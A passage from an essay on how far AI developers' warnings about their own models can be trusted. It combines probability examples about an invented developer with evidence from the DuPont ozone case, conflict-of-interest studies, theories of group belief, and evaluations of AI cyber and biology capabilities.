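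Two years later DuPont still resisted going further. On 4 March 1988, after three senators had asked the company to stop making CFCs, its chairman wrote that "scientific evidence does not point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions". *Du Pont*, a hostile case study by Greenpeace, reprints the letter. That March an international scientific panel reported that ozone over the northern hemisphere had already fallen by 1.7 to 3 percent. The timeline *Additional Dates of Interest* records that three weeks after the refusal, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs as substitutes became available.

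A DuPont official later testified that nobody had discussed the financial effect that week. This may be true, but Maxwell and Briscoe argue that DuPont made the important decision in 1986, when managers already understood the commercial side. They also note that the company knew the panel's findings would soon lead to stricter rules. But the substitutes were not ready. The Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry* reported that the appliance industry was still "pinning its hopes on Du Pont" for a new refrigerant.

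The danger was real throughout. Aircraft measurements over Antarctica in 1987 had strongly linked chlorine compounds to the ozone loss, and Molina and Rowland shared a Nobel Prize in 1995 for their work. By 2017 the world had phased out 99% of controlled ozone-depleting substances, and Andersen and colleagues expect the ozone layer to recover by the end of the century if countries keep to the rules. DuPont stood to gain in 1975 if people thought CFCs were harmless, but by 1988 it stood to gain if they thought CFCs were harmful. Anyone who inferred the chemistry from DuPont's interests would have had to reverse their conclusion when those interests changed.

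One case doesn't show how often self-interested warnings are right, and this one is famous partly because the danger was real. It also differs from the dispute over AI because independent scientists had discovered and measured the danger, so nobody had to take DuPont's word for it. An AI developer may be the only one to have tested the model it warns about.

### What a motive takes away

When a company's word is all we have, its motive is a good reason to rely on that word less. In *Ad Hominem Arguments* (1998) and other works, the Canadian philosopher Douglas Walton argued that attacking a person's credibility can be legitimate when the case depends on it, as when a lawyer questions a witness about a bribe. The mistake is to treat the attack as refuting what the person said, when it only gives us less reason to take their word for it. Barnes, Johnston and colleagues (2018), in *The effect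 of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims*, likewise observe that a scientist's conflict of interest might be relevant to their claims, so mentioning it is not necessarily a fallacy.

A motive can thus remove a reason to believe a claim without being a reason to disbelieve it. Once the manager of the water plant had proof that the warning was strategic, she returned to the probability she started with. If Larkfield had published a program that anyone could run against a copy of a plant's control system, she wouldn't have to take its word, and the chief executive's shares would hardly matter.

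The best evidence for discounting interested claims in this way comes from medical research. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues, combined 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. The sponsored studies found the product effective 1.27 times as often (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37), and their overall conclusions favoured it 1.34 times as often (1.19 to 1.51). So if half of the other studies found a product effective, about 64% of the sponsored ones would. The evidence was of moderate quality on effectiveness and low quality on conclusions.

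This is a substantial bias, but a favourable sponsored study is still some evidence that a drug works. Suppose that half of all new drugs work, and that independent studies favour 75% of those that work and 25% of those that don't. Sponsored studies might favour 82% and 45%, which would fit the ratio of 1.27. A favourable independent study would raise the probability that a drug works from 50% to 75%, and a favourable sponsored study would raise it to about 65%. These rates are invented, and with other rates a favourable sponsored study could provide almost no evidence. But it would count against the drug only if companies got favourable results more often for drugs that fail than for drugs that work.

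The discount is harder to apply to a danger claim, because Larkfield might want its tests to show either that the model is powerful or that it is safe to sell. A reader who doesn't know which result the company wanted can't tell which results to discount.

### How true statements can mislead

A true statement can be much weaker evidence than it seems if a company picked it from many results. Suppose Larkfield's engineers have their model attack 20 simulated water plants. Each attack has a 50% chance of success if the model is dangerous, and a 10% chance if it isn't, because of some quirk in the simulation. Larkfield picks one success and reports that its model broke into a realistic copy of a water plant.

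If the manager assumes that this was the only test, the report has a likelihood ratio of 0.5/0.1, or 5, and raises her estimate of the probability of danger from 0.20 to 0.56. But Larkfield would have had at least one success to report about 88% of the time even if the model were harmless, and almost always if it were dangerous. The correct ratio is therefore about 1.14, which raises her estimate only to 0.22.

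To avoid this mistake, the manager needs to know how many attacks there were and how many succeeded, not Larkfield's motive. Two successes out of 20 would bring her probability close to zero, and ten out of 20 would bring it close to one. If she knows there were 20 attacks and Larkfield refuses to describe the other 19, she can reasonably suspect that most of them failed.

The selection can also happen before there are any results. Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) reports that, according to Lundh and colleagues, a sponsor can influence how researchers frame the question, design the study, choose which results to publish, and "spin" the conclusions. For instance, a company could compare its drug with a weak competitor and report the comparison accurately.

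The Cochrane review by Lundh and colleagues found no difference between sponsored and other studies on most of the usual signs of bias, including selective reporting of outcomes. Sponsored studies did better at blinding, which means keeping participants or researchers from knowing who receives which treatment. But their conclusions agreed with their results 0.83 times as often as those of other studies did. The review concludes that the usual checklists don't capture the bias. For AI tests, too, it may be worth asking who chose what to test, as well as whether anyone altered the results.

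DuPont was selective in this way on both sides of the ozone question. While defending CFCs, it stressed how uncertain the science was. After it had committed to substitutes, Maxwell and Briscoe write, it stressed the risk of delay and in 1991 encouraged the US government to move faster. The uncertainty and the risk were both real, but in each period DuPont emphasized the one that helped its business.

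### Why a strategic source may still follow the facts

In the earlier probability formula, a strategic developer warns equally often whether or not the danger is real. This assumption is reasonable if nobody can catch the developer giving a false warning. But if the developer is likely to be caught and lose a lot of money as a result, it has to pay attention to the facts even if it cares only about money.

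Suppose a warning would earn Larkfield an amount *G*, and that it would lose *L* if outsiders showed the warning to be false. Let *q* be the chance that they would expose a false warning, and *p* the probability that Larkfield itself gives to the danger after its own tests. Its expected loss from warning is (1 − *p*)*qL*, so the warning pays only if

*p* > 1 − *G*/(*qL*).

If *G* is $20 million, *L* is $100 million and *q* is 0.25, Larkfield will warn whenever it thinks the danger is more than 20% likely. It would insincerely announce as fact a danger it thought only 30% likely, but it would stay quiet about one it thought 10% likely. If *q* rises to 0.5, it will warn only when it thinks the danger is more than 60% likely. If *q* falls to 0.1, it will always warn, because *qL* is then only $10 million, which is less than *G*.

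A strategic Larkfield that fears exposure might therefore warn with probability 0.9 when the danger is real and 0.3 when it isn't, the same rates as the sincere developer in the earlier example. Its warning would then have the same likelihood ratio of 3 and raise the manager's probability from 0.20 to the same 0.43. Proof that Larkfield was sincere would not change this figure, because a sincere developer would warn at the same rates. A strategic developer could even be the better source. If fear of a lawsuit made it check its results more carefully, and this cut its false alarm rate to 0.1 while it still warned of real dangers with probability 0.9, its warning would have a ratio of 9 and raise her probability to 0.69.

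This helps more with some danger claims than others. If a developer says a model can do something now, outsiders with access can test the claim, as they could when Anthropic said Claude Mythos Preview could find security flaws. A false forecast is harder to expose, particularly one limited to what "could" happen. Nobody will be able to show that a forecast of extinction was wrong for many years, if ever. A company about to sell shares might also benefit from a false warning long before anyone exposes it, and its executives might have left by then.

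### How people respond to a conflict of interest

Barnes and colleagues tested whether people react more strongly to a bad motive or to bad evidence. Participants read short scientific claims, such as that a chemical in a brand of foot powder reduces the risk of some cancers. Some claims came with an extra sentence, such as one saying that the study had no control group or that the scientist had been a paid consultant to the manufacturer for eight years. Participants were told to judge the truth of the claim, not the scientist, and rated it from 1 (strongly favour) to 6 (strongly oppose). The first experiment had 439 students and the second 199 American adults.

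The figures show how far each kind of information moved the average rating towards opposition.

| What participants learned | Students | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| The study had a flaw | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| The scientist had a conflict of interest | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| The scientist faked data in this study | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| The scientist faked data in an earlier study | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| The scientist's degree came from a university with low standards | 0.07 | 0.07 |
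| Other researchers thought the scientist sloppy | 0.15 | 0.12 |

A conflict of interest lowered belief by about as much as a flaw in the study, or even fraud, did. The differences among the first four rows were not statistically significant. Barnes and colleagues had expected the flaw to matter more than the conflict, because a flaw is always relevant.

The participants were not obviously unreasonable. They knew nothing else about the foot powder, so the scientist's word was most of their evidence. They also may not have concluded that the claims were false. Barnes and colleagues mention one claim that had an average rating of 3.03 without extra information. If the other claims started near that rating, a shift of 0.6 would take them to about the middle of the scale, where people should end up if they have lost their reason to believe a claim and have no reason to deny it.

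The last two rows are more worrying because participants hardly reacted to doubts about the scientist's competence, although a careless scientist can be as unreliable as a biased one. Participants were told only that other people thought the scientist was sloppy, which may have weakened the effect. But if people respond to AI warnings the same way, they will look closely at what the companies earn and give too little attention to how good the companies' tests are.

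Suspicion of a motive can also make people examine evidence more carefully. Gierth and Bromme (2020), in *Beware of vested interests*, showed German-speaking participants a table of results on whether chocolate milk improves memory more than plain milk, together with a tweet that misinterpreted it. People often misread this kind of table. In a similar table, 98 patients recover on drug A and 49 don't, while 63 recover on drug B and 21 don't. Many people choose drug A because 98 is the largest number, but three quarters of the patients on drug B recovered and only two thirds of those on drug A did.

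The tweet argued either for or against chocolate milk, and it came from a university scientist, a spokesman for public health insurance or a lobbyist for a chocolate milk company. When the lobbyist argued for his own product, the odds that participants would read the table correctly were 2.31 times as high as when he argued against it. The direction of the argument made no clear difference for the other two speakers. The effect was greater among participants who were good with numbers.

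The result is fairly fragile. Only 58% of the 507 participants remembered who had written the tweet, and Gierth and Bromme excluded the rest, so the comparison for the lobbyist rests on 107 people. The tweet was also wrong in every version, and there were only two possible answers, so a participant who assumed that the lobbyist was lying would have been right without looking at the table. The stronger effect among numerate participants suggests that some of them did the calculation, but an experiment in which the lobbyist was sometimes right would show whether suspicion improves people's judgment or just makes them disagree.

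People seem to pay less attention to a critic's interests than to the critic's expertise. In *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief* (van Antwerpen, Green and colleagues, 2025), participants read 16 short news articles in which a scientist made a claim and a second person called it debatable. Sometimes the second person had a vested interest, such as a job at a company that made weight loss pills. Among 105 Australian psychology students, average belief in the original claim was 6.06 out of 10 when the critic had such an interest and 5.67 when the critic didn't. The critic's interest had no clear effect in two further experiments, with 110 people from many countries and 105 Australians. The critic's expertise affected belief in all three experiments.

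In their last experiment, van Antwerpen and colleagues also asked participants to rate the critic's trustworthiness. Participants gave critics with a vested interest 3.96 out of 10 and those without one 4.95, so many of them had noticed the interest and disapproved of it. Yet they were no more inclined to believe the scientist whom the critic had attacked. The conflicts of interest were fairly subtle, and participants identified them less reliably than they identified expertise, so a more obvious conflict might have had more effect. An executive who publicly calls a rival's AI warning overblown may also have something to sell. These results suggest that readers could distrust him for it and still let his objection weaken their belief in the warning.

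## Whether a company has a single motive or belief to test

A developer may not have a single motive for its warning or a single belief about the danger, though people who ask whether it is sincere usually assume that it does. An executive can have several motives at once, and people at a company can disagree about what its systems might do.

### Two motives, each strong enough alone

Suppose the chief executive of Larkfield, the invented developer, publishes a warning about her model both because she fears what it could do to water treatment plants and because the warning will help her sell a security service. If either reason alone would have led her to publish it, there may be no answer to which was her real motive, just as there is no answer to which of two nails is holding up a picture that either could hold alone.

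The same difficulty arises in the ethics of Immanuel Kant, which gives moral worth to actions that people do from duty. Ferguson's *Kant on Duty in the Groundwork* describes the disagreement over what that requires when someone also has other motives. Richard Henson holds that duty must have been sufficient by itself to produce the action, while Barbara Herman holds that it must have been the primary motive. Noa Latham objects that we can't make sense of a person who has several motives but acts on only one.

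Larkfield's chief executive passes a test like Henson's, because her fear alone would have made her publish the warning. But greed alone would have done so too, so a critic who proves that she would have published it for money hasn't ruled out that she would also have published it out of fear. A test like Herman's requires ranking her motives, and if Latham is right, they may have no ranking.

She might also have needed both motives to speak. Perhaps she believes in the danger but would not have warned the public unless it helped sales. Her warning would still be sincere.

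Even the commercial motive can give a company conflicting incentives. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes OpenAI and Anthropic trying to convince Wall Street that their businesses were sound and growing, while assuring governments that their models posed no unacceptable risk. A company in that position may profit from a little alarm about its models but lose out if there is too much.

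### Who counts as the company

Suppose Larkfield has 200 staff and warns that its model threatens water treatment plants. Of its 60 researchers, 50 believe the warning. So do 20 of the 139 other employees, most of whom work in sales. Many of the rest think the warning is exaggerated but earn commission by repeating it. The chief executive believes the warning and profits from it.

In *Three kinds of collective attitudes*, Christian List distinguishes three things people can mean by a group's belief. One is aggregate belief, a summary of what the members think, such as the majority view. List points out that a group has no aggregate view until somebody chooses a rule for combining the members' views. Only 71 of Larkfield's 200 people believe the warning, so a majority vote of the staff would reject it, but a vote of the researchers would endorse it by five to one.

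A common belief is one that every member holds, believes that all the others hold, and so on. Larkfield has no common belief in the danger, because most of its staff do not believe in it. A corporate belief belongs to the company itself, as an agent. On this view, which List developed with Philip Pettit, a company believes whatever its organisation treats as true when it acts. If Larkfield's committees have concluded that the model is dangerous, and the company restricts access and buys insurance accordingly, it has a corporate belief in the danger.

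Pettigrew (2022), in *Believing is said of groups in many ways*, finds still more meanings. For instance, the share of members who must believe something for the group to count as believing it can depend on what the listener will do with the answer. If 70% of a panel of climate scientists believe something, that may be enough to tell a curious friend that the panel believes it, but not enough to tell a policymaker who is about to act on it. Pettigrew concludes that people should stop ascribing beliefs to groups. The manager of a water plant would lose little if they did, since she learns more from "50 of the 60 researchers think so" than from "Larkfield thinks so".

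### When a company lies

Courts and the public still want to know whether companies lie, and a company lies only if it contradicts something it believes. In *Group belief*, published by Oxford University Press, Jennifer Lackey gives the example of a slightly fictionalised Philip Morris. All the tobacco company's directors believe that smoking causes lung cancer, but because of the money at stake, they agree that the company's official position is that it doesn't. Some philosophers, notably Margaret Gilbert, hold that a group believes whatever its members openly agree to accept as its view. On that account, Philip Morris believes its official position and isn't lying. Lackey considers this a decisive objection to the account.

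Gilbert's account would apply equally to a false alarm. If Larkfield's executives all thought the model harmless but agreed to treat it as dangerous, the company would count as believing its own warning.

*Group Lies and the Narrative Constraint* (Hormio, 2022) quotes Lackey's alternative, which is based on a group's operative members, the people with authority over the matter. On this account, a group believes something if a significant percentage of these members believe it and their reasons, taken together, are not substantively incoherent. The group lies if it states something it believes to be false, intending to deceive.

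Suppose five executives decide whether Larkfield issues the warning. The chief executive and the two heads of research believe it, and the two heads of sales think it false. Three out of five is a significant share, so on Lackey's account the company believes its warning, provided the three have compatible reasons. But if Larkfield had left the decision to the heads of sales, the same words would have been a lie, even though the model would have been the same.

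The condition about reasons is controversial. An earlier blog post, *Believing is said of groups in many ways* (2021), describes eleven tobacco directors who all believe that smoking causes cancer. Six correctly remember that the research found one chemical responsible, and five wrongly remember that it found another responsible and ruled out the first. Because their reasons conflict, on Lackey's account the company doesn't believe that smoking causes cancer and can deny it without lying, which seems wrong. Conflicting reasons still matter when judging the danger. If Larkfield's three believers fear the model for contradictory reasons, some of them are mistaken about it, and their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

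A company can also reach a conclusion that nobody in it accepts. Philip Pettit (2003), in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, calls the underlying problem the discursive dilemma. Suppose Larkfield leaves its warning to a panel of three engineers. They agree that the danger is serious only if the answer to each of three questions is yes.

| | Can the model break in? | Could criminals get hold of it? | Would plant staff struggle to regain control? | Is the danger serious? |
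|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer A | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Engineer B | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Engineer C | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

If the panel votes on the three questions and derives its conclusion from the results, Larkfield will warn of a serious danger, but if it votes directly on the conclusion, Larkfield will say nothing. Pettit argues that groups with a purpose tend to keep their collective views consistent, even when that means accepting a conclusion that every member rejects. On his account, Larkfield could issue the warning sincerely. Lackey would deny that Larkfield believed the warning, because none of the engineers believes it. Leaked messages from all three engineers would look like proof of a lie, even though each had answered every question honestly.

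Changing the voting rule will not generally remove the problem. List and Pettit proved that, except in special cases, no rule can guarantee that a group's views are consistent and complete if its view on each question depends only on members' views on that question.

### Spokespeople who don't speak for their experts

Hormio argues that a group can be lying even when its spokesperson believes every word, if that spokesperson is powerful and disagrees with the group's experts. In 2019, for example, the new head of the US Environmental Protection Agency, a former coal lobbyist, said that climate change was not the top environmental crisis, although the agency's scientists had written otherwise for years. Hormio thinks an honest group statement must come from a good-faith look at the evidence, and must either fit what the group already knows or explain why it doesn't.

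If Larkfield's chief executive sincerely announced a danger that her test team had spent months ruling out, she would pass a sincerity test, but the company would fail Hormio's test. Someone who wanted to know whether the danger was real would do better to read the test team's reports.

Hyska (2023), in *On Group Lies and Lying to Oneself*, imagines a drug company's spokeswoman who has to say at a press conference whether an opioid pill is safe when crushed. She guesses that the company believes it is. The directors have all seen confidential tests showing that it isn't, but each may wrongly suppose that the others haven't. When people misjudge how many of their colleagues agree with them, psychologists call it pluralistic ignorance. It could distort the evidence from an AI company's internal messages, because researchers who privately doubt a danger may write as if they feared it, each thinking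 that the others fear it.

### Divided staff at Anthropic and OpenAI

These puzzles arise in practice because real companies are divided. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources who knew of the two companies' internal debates. The sources said many employees no longer believed that the strongest unreleased models could be released safely. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely. They also disagreed about whether to keep future models for internal use.

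It would be hard to say what either company believed about whether its models could be made safe, and insiders disagree about who is most afraid. Several employees told Mills that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. Two months earlier, according to Fortune (2026), an AI researcher had said that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic, likewise wrote that executives and senior researchers voiced more fear in private than in the press. Both accounts could be right if the most worried senior people are researchers, or if executives are worried but less than their staff would like.

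Mills's sources also feared that executives would choose profit over safety. OpenAI's spokesperson responded that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that the company might hold back "even when it costs us", and that it had delayed pretraining of a recent model to allow for more security. These responses describe policy but don't show how many people at either company think the policy is enough. The anonymous sources' accounts don't show this either, because two dozen people are a small part of two large workforces and worried employees have more reason to talk to a reporter than contented ones.

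### Karpf's ranking of Amodei's motives

Karpf believes that Dario Amodei means his warnings, but says that the concern "takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", a criticism that doesn't depend on anyone lying. His evidence is that Anthropic was leading the AI race, had reported two profitable quarters in a row and was pressing on with its share listing, which has since gone ahead.

He finds the same order of priorities in Amodei's plan for outside evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and Karpf expects that evaluators who work beside its staff for a fifth of the pay will eventually apply to join them. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron, the energy company whose fraudulent books the accounting firm had audited.

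One share listing is weak evidence that commerce wins whenever the two motives conflict, if that is what "takes a back seat" means. Amodei may think that the money keeps a careful company at the front of the field, though Karpf could fairly reply that this reasoning would excuse almost anything profitable. But even if Karpf ranks the motives correctly, the ranking concerns how much power Amodei should have. Karpf agrees with Amodei that a commercial race can make serious harm from AI more likely, and more proof of Amodei's sincerity wouldn't answer him, because he already accepts that Amodei is sincere.

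### Without the gain, or without the danger

Critics who ask whether a company "would have said it anyway" may be asking whether it would have given the warning if it had gained nothing, or whether it would have done so if the danger had not been real.

Suppose Larkfield's leaders believe their warning and would publish it even if it lost them money. Their simulated plants lack ordinary alarms, so the model breaks into most of them whether or not it could break into a real one. A competitor called Denholt cares only about money and warns of danger only when that helps it sell a security service. But because it fears lawsuits, Denholt pays outside engineers to attack real plants, with the owners' permission, and publishes a warning only if they get in.

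| | Larkfield | Denholt |
|---|---|---|
| Would it warn if it gained nothing? | Yes | No |
| Chance that it warns if the danger is real | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Chance that it warns if the danger is not real | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| A 0.20 probability of danger becomes | 0.22 | 0.75 |

The manager of a water plant should worry far more about Denholt's warning, even though Larkfield's people are much more admirable. Denholt also believes what it says, but it would do badly on any test that required a sacrifice.

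The usual sincerity tests, such as looking for sacrifices or reading private messages, try to establish whether a company would still give its warning if it had nothing to gain. None of them checks whether it would still give the warning if there were no danger. Checking this requires evidence about how the warning came about, such as whether the company's own tests ever show a model to be harmless, and whether the company says so when they do.

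### Whether conduct reveals the dominant motive

A sceptic might answer that we can watch whether a company acts out of fear or for profit when the two would lead to different choices, without needing to know what anyone there privately feels.

This is a sensible way to study priorities, but it needs a choice on which the two motives conflict. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model in August 2026 because it could not rule out critical hacking capabilities. OpenAI seems to have put caution first. About two weeks later, it announced that it would soon release Astra broadly but at first limit the model's most powerful hacking capabilities to trusted testers. A critic could say that OpenAI sacrificed little, and a defender could say that it used the time to put a safeguard in place. The delay may also have protected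 OpenAI from blame for a disaster just before its share listing, in which case both motives were reasons to delay.

A company can withhold a model without showing restraint or making a sacrifice. That same month Anthropic disclosed a stronger model, "Model 2", which it had no plans to release. Anthropic said that it routinely trains exploratory models it doesn't intend to release, and Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff were using the model heavily for their own work.

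Conduct is even harder to interpret when a group decides. In one of Pettit's examples, the employees who own a company consider giving up a pay rise to buy protection against electrocution. They will do it if the danger is serious, the protection works and the loss is bearable. Each of three employees rejects a different condition, so all three oppose the sacrifice, but a majority accepts each condition. If they vote on each condition separately, they give up the pay rise, and an outsider would wrongly take this as strong evidence that they wanted to.

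A company's conduct more often shows who won an internal argument than a single motive or belief. If Larkfield delays its model, the researchers may have persuaded the sales staff, or the lawyers may have alarmed everyone.

### What continued development can show

People who judge developers' sincerity by their conduct most often argue that developers would stop building AI if they believed their own warnings. Developers answer that if one company stopped alone, less careful rivals would take the lead. The researcher quoted in Fortune says companies keep building both because they fear this and because they face commercial pressure.

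A person who cared only about preventing disaster could accept this answer. Suppose Larkfield's chief executive puts the chance of a catastrophe at 10% if Larkfield keeps building, 12% if it stops alone and 3% if everyone stops. She should keep building and campaign for a general halt. She should do the same if the first two figures were 50% and 52%. Because her decision to continue depends on the gap between those two figures, it is weak evidence of how large she thinks the danger is.

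Continuing to develop AI would count against a developer's sincerity if many developers who believed their own warnings would have stopped. Suppose half of sincere developers would stop, and no strategic ones would. If Larkfield started with an even chance of being sincere, seeing it continue should lower that chance to one in three. In the earlier water plant calculation, a warning from a developer of unknown motive raised the probability of danger from 0.20 to 0.27. With the lower chance of sincerity, the warning would raise it only to 0.24.

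The companies' answer still needs support. Every developer can say that its rivals are worse, but the least careful one would be wrong. Some evidence suggests that others will take a cautious company's place. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) reports that after Anthropic refused demands from the Pentagon in early 2026, the Defense Department cut its use of Claude, and within hours OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks.

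It is harder to establish whether the replacement would be less careful. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, gave Anthropic the best overall grade in its summer 2026 safety index, a C+, and OpenAI a C. Both received a D+ on existential safety, the category closest to the companies' most serious warnings. eWeek's *Anthropic Researcher Quits* reports these grades and adds that Coxon did not think Anthropic was cutting corners, but feared that competition could eventually push even a careful company into accepting greater risks. If he is right, the difference in care that justifies staying in the race may shrink over time.

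The race excuses a company for staying at the frontier, but it doesn't excuse everything the company does there. Max Tegmark, who leads the Future of Life Institute, argues in Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals* that AI companies stalled regulation for years, which helped create the race they now cite. Anthropic replies that it has long called for regulation. Lobbying records could be used to test both claims, and they would be better evidence of sincerity than the decision to keep building. A developer that fights a rule that would also bind its competitors can't use the excuse that it would be stopping alone, unless the competitors it fears are in countries where the rule wouldn't apply.

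## What technical evaluation can and cannot settle

Claims about what a model can do now are the easiest danger claims to test, because outsiders with access can have the model try. Uplift is harder to test because it also depends on the people using the model. Until a forecast's date arrives, researchers can test only the assumptions behind it. A probability of extinction, such as Evan Hubinger's 10%, may never be tested directly.

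### Claude Mythos Preview and the missing error rate

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. It said the model had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities (security flaws that a program's makers don't know about), including some in every major operating system and web browser. It gave access only to a limited group of companies, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could prepare before other people had models with the same skills.

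Sceptics called this marketing. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super-hacker, it's a sales pitch* reported that the claim of thousands of severe flaws relied on just 198 manual reviews, and that many of the flaws were in older software or impossible to exploit. *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, a post on the security blog flyingpenguin, pointed out that the model's 244-page system card, the technical document released with it, contains no count of zero-days. The figure of "thousands" came from Anthropic's launch post and its Glasswing announcement.

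Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, made a more useful objection in comments reproduced by the institute, noting that Anthropic gave no false-positive rate and no comparison with existing automated security tools. If a program reports 5,000 flaws and 4,500 are genuine, that is a serious discovery. But if only 500 are, its users will spend most of their time on false alarms, and an ordinary scanner might have found the same 500.

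Khlaaf also said that the restricted release served Anthropic's "safety first" image and made it harder for independent experts to check the claims. Her remark about Anthropic's image concerns its motive, but the missing figures would matter just as much if the company had nothing to gain. Another commentator, Ajder, disagreed with the charge of "security theatre" and thought the claims appeared substantial.

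A sample of 198 findings is large enough to give a useful estimate if reviewers chose it at random. If 90% of the sample were genuine, for example, they could be fairly confident that the rate for the whole set was between about 85% and 93%. But if they picked the most promising findings, the sample would reveal little about the rest.

### What the UK's AI Security Institute found

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body, had early access to Mythos Preview and published its results the following week. According to the law firm Stephenson Harwood, its task was to find out whether the model was a meaningful advance, "not to judge Anthropic's motives". AISI had been running the same cyber-skill tests on AI models since 2023, so it could compare Mythos Preview with earlier models.

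AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes two types of test. In one, capture-the-flag challenges, a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of data. No model could complete the expert-level challenges before April 2025, and Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time. It also completed more than 85% of the easier, apprentice-level challenges, as UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It's Hyped Up to Be?* notes, but other recent models did about as well.

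Each challenge tests one skill, whereas a real attack may take dozens of steps in sequence. AISI therefore also used cyber ranges, which are simulated networks. One, The Last Ones, takes 32 steps from first reconnaissance to control of a company's whole network, and AISI estimates that people would need 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, and did so in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

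Mythos Preview failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which focuses on technology that controls industrial equipment. AISI warned that this didn't necessarily show the model was bad at attacking such equipment, because it had got stuck in the range's ordinary IT systems.

The ranges were easier than real networks in some ways. They had no active defenders or common security tools, and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms. The simulated water plants of Larkfield, the invented developer, had much the same faults. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself once it had network access, but said it "cannot say for sure" whether the model could attack well-defended ones. Ten attempts is also too few to measure a success rate precisely. A model that succeeds in 3 of 10 could have a true success rate on that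 range of anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

AISI's tests confirmed that the model was a real advance in carrying out long attacks, but demonstrated a danger only to weakly defended networks. They did not check the claim about thousands of zero-day flaws in real software, so they did not answer Khlaaf's objection.

In May, AISI tested a newer version of the model, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). With so few attempts, the improvement on The Last Ones could be luck, but no model had completed Cooling Tower before. April's failure therefore did not show that industrial networks would stay out of reach.

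Anthropic also published figures from Project Glasswing, which Davi Ottenheimer, the critic behind the flyingpenguin blog, sets out. The model had reported 23,019 flaws and rated 6,202 of them as high or critical. People had checked 1,752, and 90.6% of those, or nearly 1,600, were genuine. Ottenheimer rightly objects to treating 23,019 as a count of real bugs.

But 90.6% is high, and it is close to the kind of figure Khlaaf had asked for. If the checked flaws were typical of the 6,202, about 5,600 would be genuine, which would support the claim of "thousands". The estimate depends on how people chose which flaws to check first, and it doesn't cover the other 16,800 or so, which the model rated as less serious. The figures also don't show how many of the flaws existing tools would have found.

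This testing does not clarify whether Anthropic restricted the model out of caution or for publicity. In *Is Claude Mythos "Terrifying" or Just Hype?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport argues that people should almost entirely discount AI companies' claims. A reader could follow his advice and still accept AISI's results, because AISI ran the model itself. Those results fit less well with Newport's suggestion that Mythos might be a version of Opus 4.6 tuned to do better on a handful of benchmarks.

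### A randomised trial of AI help in the laboratory

A model that answers hard questions about biology may not be much help to a beginner in a laboratory. In early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, but it was unclear whether a novice could use its answers.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, report a randomised trial of this question from the summer of 2025. They recruited 153 people from the Boston area with little laboratory experience. They randomly chose 77 who could use AI models as well as the internet, while the other 76 could use only the internet. Participants worked alone for eight weeks in a real laboratory on five tasks that together resemble part of the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The AI group had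 the leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group had produced them.

Only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 27% with AI and 12% without.

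AI may still have helped, because so few people succeeded in either group that the trial could easily have missed a large effect. If AI doubled the odds of success, the trial had about a 64% chance of producing a result that was not statistically significant. If AI made no difference, that chance was about 95%. The likelihood ratio is 0.64/0.95, or about 0.67, so someone who had thought a doubling and no effect equally likely should lower the probability of a doubling from 50% to about 40%. If AI tripled the odds, the chance of a non-significant result was only about 27%, so the same calculation against no effect lowers the probability of a tripling from 50% to about 22%.

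The exact numbers are somewhat less favorable to AI than this, because the AI group did slightly worse. Other measures favored AI. More of the AI group reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In an analysis added afterwards, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They conclude that the benefit was probably modest, and caution against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

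People may also need practice to get good help from a model. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports a study in which novices worked on biology problems at a computer instead of at a laboratory bench. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. But the models alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices weren't getting as much help from the models as they could have.

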